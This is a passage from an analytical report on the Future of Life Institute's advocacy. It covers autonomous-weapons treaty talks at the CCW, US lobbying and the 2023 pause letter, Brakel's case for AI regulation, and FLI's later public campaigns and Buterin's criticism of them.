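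FLI therefore put its effort back into the CCW, the forum it had wanted states to leave. On 23 September 2026 it co-sponsored a meeting in New York with Nigeria, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines, the UN human rights office, the Red Cross and The Elders, a group of former leaders. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026), ministers and UN officials there urged the CCW to begin treaty negotiations in November. Hehir made the same demand. The co-sponsorship shows that FLI had good access to diplomats, but the meeting cannot explain the 70 states' position, which they had declared earlier that month.

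### The case against a treaty

Opponents argue first that existing law is enough. The United States held in 2021 that international humanitarian law, which governs how parties fight wars, and national measures to apply it were sufficient. Israel agrees that the law is adequate and sees "operational advantages" in the weapons. FLI replies that existing law does not settle how much control an operator needs to make the judgements the law requires, a gap the Red Cross had also noted. It adds that judges may struggle to hold anyone responsible when a weapon kills people its user did not mean to attack.

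Russia, India and the United States have also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Russia's delegates pointed out in 2022 that machines cannot panic. FLI accepts that better systems may eventually help armies obey the law, but warns that a weapon that can reliably distinguish between people would also be effective for genocide and targeted killing. It cites war games by RAND, a US research organisation, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Escalation is a serious danger, but it does not rebut the claim that a particular attack might kill fewer bystanders.

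Verification is a harder problem for FLI. A drone that waits for permission to fire may differ from one that does not by only a few lines of software. Inspectors could not see that difference from outside, and an army could change the software after they left. FLI's guide offers no solution to this. The closest thing to an answer comes from Jones, who wanted an enforcement mechanism but argued that the Biological Weapons Convention had done more good than harm without one. That convention's history also supports the sceptics, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme.

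The remaining objection is that rivals would ignore a treaty, leaving the states that obeyed it at a disadvantage. FLI points out that the United States, Russia and China never ratified the 1997 landmine treaty but still adopted policies limiting the use and production of mines. It also expects a treaty to make it harder for armed groups to obtain autonomous weapons, and suggests that Washington and Beijing could agree informally on core principles. The landmine example has become less persuasive since FLI used it, because Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced in 2025 that they would leave the landmine treaty over the threat from Russia.

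FLI answers those who think the world is too divided for a new treaty by pointing to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, which states agreed on during the Cold War. But both superpowers wanted those treaties, while the United States and Russia are the main objectors to a treaty on autonomous weapons.

### The decision of November 2026

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, and his account of the closed sessions relies partly on what delegates told him.

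By his account, Russia and the United States weakened the text step by step. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both. By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the words "prohibitions and restrictions".

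States therefore agreed on 21 November to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years, and left open whether it would be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement in 2026. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

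FLI's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) was harsher. In it, Tegmark described an "empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years while the weapons killed civilians. He somewhat understated the change, since in 2021 states had agreed only to work on "possible measures" and they now have to produce an instrument by 2028, though any one of them can still block it. Tegmark urged frustrated governments to take the issue to "an assembly where their voices will be heard", presumably the General Assembly, which FLI's 2024 guide had described as the most likely place for a treaty to emerge.

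## Washington, the pause letter and the turn to public campaigns

FLI's first work in the United States was technical and drew little attention. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began drafting an AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Jared Brown, then FLI's senior adviser for government affairs, asked NIST that year to account for the combined risk of AI failures that are unlikely but would do great harm. He also wanted the framework to cover alignment, the problem of making ever more powerful systems do what people intend.

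NIST's first draft, in March 2022, did highlight low-probability events, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) commended it for that. Many other organisations commented too, so the draft is only weak evidence of FLI's influence. FLI then asked for more on catastrophic risk, general-purpose systems and "loyalty", roughly whether a system serves its user or someone else. Its lobbying fits this interest, as the bills ProPublica lists include the Commerce, Justice and Science spending acts for 2022 and 2023, which fund NIST along with much else.

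The framework's weakness was that nobody had to use it. That August, the Future of Life Institute (2022) pointed out that companies would adopt it only out of self-interest, for example to win customers' goodwill or a lighter sentence in court. FLI still welcomed the finished version as a "global public good" in its *Statement Regarding the Release of NIST's AI RMF* (2023). Three months later, FLI complained that the framework let companies "accept" the risks they created for everyone else.

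### The pause letter and its demands

The change in between was the open letter of 22 March 2023, in which FLI called on AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. More than 30,000 people had signed it by September. Critics including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, whose research FLI had cited in the letter, thought it neglected the harm AI was already doing.

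The headlines were about the pause, but FLI had also asked for regulation. Fortune (2023) reported that the signatories wanted new authorities to oversee advanced AI and the data centres used to train it, watermarks on AI-generated content, and liability rules. The policy team turned these proposals into seven demands in *Policymaking in the Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023), published three weeks after the letter.

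The first demand was that accredited outside auditors certify powerful general-purpose systems before release, much as FLI was then asking of the EU. The second concerned computing power, which governments can measure more easily than talent or algorithms. Developers would have to complete a risk assessment before using large amounts of specialised computing, and chips would alert regulators to unauthorised training runs. FLI also wanted national AI agencies with enforcement powers, and strict liability for developers of general-purpose AI, so they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. The other demands were measures against model leaks, more money for safety research, and standards for identifying AI-generated content.

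The companies did not pause. By the end of May there was "no hint" of a pause and competition had intensified, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023). Governments responded, but did much less than the policy team had asked for.

### The Senate and Bletchley Park

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of closed forums on AI in the autumn of 2023 and invited FLI to one on 24 October. Tegmark (2023), in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark*, proposed requiring developers of highly capable general-purpose systems to obtain an independent audit and a licence before deployment. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, as it does on a drug company. "Uncontrollable" AI, by which he meant systems far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task, would not be licensed until there were sufficient protocols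 to control it. He also asked for a central federal regulator and for developers to register large purchases of computing hardware and large training runs.

Tegmark argued that a ban would sacrifice little, since existing AI could deliver nearly all the benefits anyone had yet conceived. That claim now looks wrong, because later models have done science and mathematics far beyond GPT-4. His stronger argument was that weak safety rules had hurt the nuclear industry more than strict ones would have. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the United States authorised no new nuclear plants for over 30 years.

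The forums led to a policy roadmap in May 2024, but no comprehensive law followed. Licensing in particular lost support. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, called licensing "the wrong path" in April 2024, after months of conversations with IBM and its allies. Ted Lieu, a Democrat whose plan for an AI commission FLI had cited in its seven demands, said he would need to know exactly what threat a law was meant to stop.

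President Biden moved faster, issuing an executive order on 30 October 2023 that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Brakel liked that the order covered bias in housing and employment as well as the most advanced models. But he pointed out that it gave most of the work to NIST, an agency that "can't enforce anything". In February 2024 the institute went back to advising NIST, this time on its new tasks under the order (Future of Life Institute, 2024). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

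The UK's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park opened two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. Twenty-eight countries agreed a statement on AI's potentially catastrophic risks. Brakel said during the summit that he would have laughed anyone who predicted this in February "out of the room". As FLI had recommended in September, the hosts invited China and arranged for another summit to be held within six months. Other groups had similar ideas, and the invitation to China followed weeks of argument among governments. Brakel acknowledged that the summit created no regulator or binding rules.

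### Brakel's case for regulation

Brakel explained his views most fully in *Mark Brakel on the UK AI Summit and the Future of AI Policy*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast recorded on the summit's second morning. The host was a colleague, but he raised the main objections to those views.

One objection was that laws come too slowly to matter. Brakel granted that dangerous AI might arrive before laws were in place, but he saw this as a reason to start early. When he joined FLI in 2021, many people in AI safety had told him to wait until systems were nearly dangerous and only then call the government. He found this "deeply frustrating", because a democracy needs years to deliberate, set up a department and hire experts.

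The opposite worry is that governments will regulate before they understand the technology. Brakel replied that rules aimed at the largest general models would not affect most useful AI. His example was AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which did not need a chatbot's enormous scale.

Brakel feared weak rules more than strict ones. He argued that a legislature that has just passed an AI law will not want to pass another, but that it can loosen a law that proves too strict, and society will have lost only time. His host objected that regulations tend to outlive their usefulness. Brakel replied that a substantial risk of extinction justifies some delay, an argument that will persuade only people who already think the risk is substantial. The EU's decision in 2026 to postpone its high-risk rules suggests he was right that strict laws can be loosened. It also shows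 that legislators will reopen an AI law within two years if industry presses them, so a law that is too weak may be less permanent than he supposed.

Brakel preferred a modest requirement that companies identify the risks of their products and publish them. He expected a company that had disclosed a danger to work hard to reduce it. Facebook had known that its news feed harmed the mental health of some girls and had not disclosed it. Liability would reinforce the requirement. Brakel admitted that a frank list of risks is what a company's lawyers would least like to see online, so a voluntary scheme would probably fail.

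Brakel applied similar reasoning to "responsible scaling", under which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. He thought Anthropic's version helpful but narrow. It included no duty to register models and did not settle who pays for harm, and even a well-meaning company has to make a profit. He wanted audits against measures that the company could not influence, instead of the looser "evals" popular among safety researchers. He hoped the word "evals" would die "very quickly".

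He described three jobs for international institutions. The first was to develop advanced AI in a body like CERN, the European physics laboratory, overseen by several governments. The second was to build scientific agreement about the risks faster than the UN's climate panel has. The third, which he considered the hardest, was to enforce rules. He would begin with the countries that expose the world to the greatest danger and let others join later, because waiting for all 193 UN members would take too long. On autonomous weapons, by contrast, FLI has looked to the UN General Assembly, partly because the leading military powers object.

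### Who gains from licences

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has argued that licensing and limits on open models favour large firms. Anyone can download an open model's weights, the numbers set during its training. Small companies and universities can build on such models without a large developer's permission, and they find it harder than a large developer does to pay for audits and licences.

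Brakel conceded part of this in the interview. He said that society once let anyone sell a potion and now requires evidence that a medicine works. This has concentrated the drug industry, he said, and most people accept that. He called open models possibly the toughest question in AI governance and compared them to nuclear physics, where the United States does not let scientists publish everything they know about building a bomb. He also recommended work by Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who argues that Meta promotes open models for commercial reasons. He thought most models that people feared losing would probably face no restrictions.

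Tegmark took a firmer line in his Senate statement, where he wanted regulators to weigh the danger of publishing a model's weights and to limit publication as a condition of the licence, because publication cannot be undone. For the most capable models, this could amount to a ban on open release. Whittaker's point about Meta's motives does not rebut Mitchell's argument, since small firms benefit from a free model whatever the reason for its release. Brakel's proposal for a publicly overseen laboratory is the better reply, but he admitted that limiting powerful systems conflicts with giving everyone access to them.

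Political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of President Trump accuse safety groups of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. Jaan Tallinn, one of FLI's five directors, was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes FLI easy to accuse. But FLI's main demands would bind Anthropic as much as its rivals, and a halt to work on superintelligence would hurt the company badly.

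### What FLI spends on lobbying

FLI spent $180,000 on lobbying Congress in 2023. By its own account, its legal limit as a 501(c)(3) charity is $1 million a year. It later hired the law firm Dentons, whose lobbyists registered to work on "artificial intelligence policy issues" and approached the House of Representatives, according to ProPublica. An unofficial tracker of lobbying filings puts FLI's total spending at about $450,000 through March 2026, but it lists only Dentons, so the figure may omit lobbying from earlier years.

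Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025 alone, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). FLI's recorded total over several years is about a third of 1% of that. However, the legal limit applies to attempts to influence legislation. It does not cover comments to an agency such as NIST or most general campaigning about AI, to which FLI has devoted much of its recent effort.

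### From experts to the public

In the summer of 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use a clause in a tax-and-spending bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. FLI opposed the ban. The clause was removed at the last minute because Senate Republicans objected, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts*. President Trump, who also prefers a single federal standard, then issued an executive order, but making such a policy last would require an act of Congress.

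The states have meanwhile gone further than Washington. New York adopted an AI safety law at the end of 2025, and in 2026 Illinois passed what the Future of Life Institute called America's strongest AI safety bill. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. That requirement is close to the first of the policy team's 2023 demands, although Illinois does not make the audit a condition of release. FLI has staff who follow state legislatures, but it is unclear how much they contributed.

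FLI's national campaigns increasingly appealed directly to the public instead of to legislators. In October 2025 it published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely. Its most prominent advocate was FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, rather than a member of the policy staff. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Trump ally Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. In a poll released with the statement, 64% of Americans agreed that superintelligence should not be developed until it was provably safe, but Congress has not enacted a ban.

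A conference in New Orleans in 2026 brought technologists and policymakers together with religious leaders to set goals for a "pro-human" movement. The declaration that FLI organised that March probably grew out of it. The website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) displays 42 organisations, among them the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders. By September more than a million people had signed. Beside FLI's demands of 2023, it is both more popular in tone and harsher:

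| | Letter and policy brief, spring 2023 | Tegmark's Senate statement, October 2023 | Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most powerful systems | Pause of at least six months | No licence until there are sufficient protocols | Prohibition on superintelligence until proven safe |
| Checks before release | Outside audit and certification | Independent audit and licence | Mandatory safety tests for consumer products |
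| Responsibility for harm | Strict liability for developers | Liability for developers, including for what their systems write | Criminal liability for executives in the worst cases |

The declaration's five principles also cover matters far from extinction, such as protecting human experience and preventing the concentration of power. A practical reason for this is that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships, according to research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety.

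FLI's communications staff appear to have led this work. Ben Cumming, its head of communications, described the declaration to The Philadelphia Inquirer as the only issue on which Bannon and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader were fighting for the same thing. Early in 2026 FLI launched a campaign called Protect What's Human. By April, a programme it started in 2025 had funded 30 media projects about AI safety, with a planned budget of $100,000 a month. That would come to $1.2 million a year, more than six times what FLI spent on lobbying Congress in 2023.

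Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told the same newspaper that the large sums going to the opposing camps had polarised the field and drawn attention away from civil rights. Her organisation signed the declaration. Brakel had called AI policy "remarkably bipartisan" in 2023, and FLI's list of signatories supports that claim for public figures. But Hickok said the Trump administration now treats AI safety as something to push back against.

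Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, was more receptive. In March 2026 he directed state agencies to work with FLI on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI. The measures were aimed at dangerous companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner. The directive named FLI as a partner, which decisions in Washington seldom did, but it was narrow and put no duties on developers.

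FLI kept working on the policy team's own subjects. By July 2026 it had opened an online hub on global governance, the part of the year's output closest to Brakel's proposals of 2023. In the autumn it held a Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, which it called "historic". No law has resulted from the assembly so far. FLI has also turned to the courts, with a hub on AI litigation and a brief in the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI.

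### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin, whose gift had paid for FLI's growth, made the sharpest criticism of this turn. On 13 March 2026 he wrote on X that he wanted to explain where he and FLI differed. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes the post at length.

Buterin's first complaint was that FLI had changed its purpose. In 2021 its staff had shown him a plan covering biological, nuclear and AI risks, as well as promoting peace and helping people find out what is true. He now saw it as devoted to large-scale political and cultural campaigning on AI. He had also expected his tokens to bring in only $10 million to $25 million, a small fraction of what FLI raised from them. He warned that coordinated political action with that much money could produce solutions that were "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended it.

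His example was biological weapons. He said FLI's main approach was to build safeguards into AI models and the machines that make DNA, so that they refuse dangerous requests. Users can bypass these safeguards with clever prompts or further training. He argued that people who rely on the safeguards may then want to ban open models, and end up supporting a single "good-guy" company that dominates the world and lets nobody catch up.

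Some of this matches what FLI's leaders had said. Brakel told the podcast in 2023 that oversight of DNA synthesis companies was an obvious measure. Like Buterin, he observed that users can easily strip the safeguards from an open model, but he concluded that some models should not be open, whereas Buterin concluded that safeguards in models are a poor defence. Brakel did not rely on safeguards alone, and he had no settled preference when asked to choose between regulating models, regulating DNA companies and monitoring wastewater for new diseases.

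The last step in Buterin's chain fits FLI poorly. Brakel's host had raised much the same worry in the interview, imagining one or two companies in partnership with a government. Brakel answered that many countries should share control, and he did not want to put "all of my eggs in the basket of one state". A prohibition on superintelligence would also stop the good-guy company. The more serious danger is enforcement. Brakel favoured exploring caps on computing power and chips that officials can switch off remotely, and both would give governments a new kind of control over who may build AI.

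Buterin criticised FLI's public campaigning but praised its best-known product, the Pro-Human AI Declaration. He called it a "very good philosophical path forward" because it aims to keep humans in charge while opposing the concentration of power.
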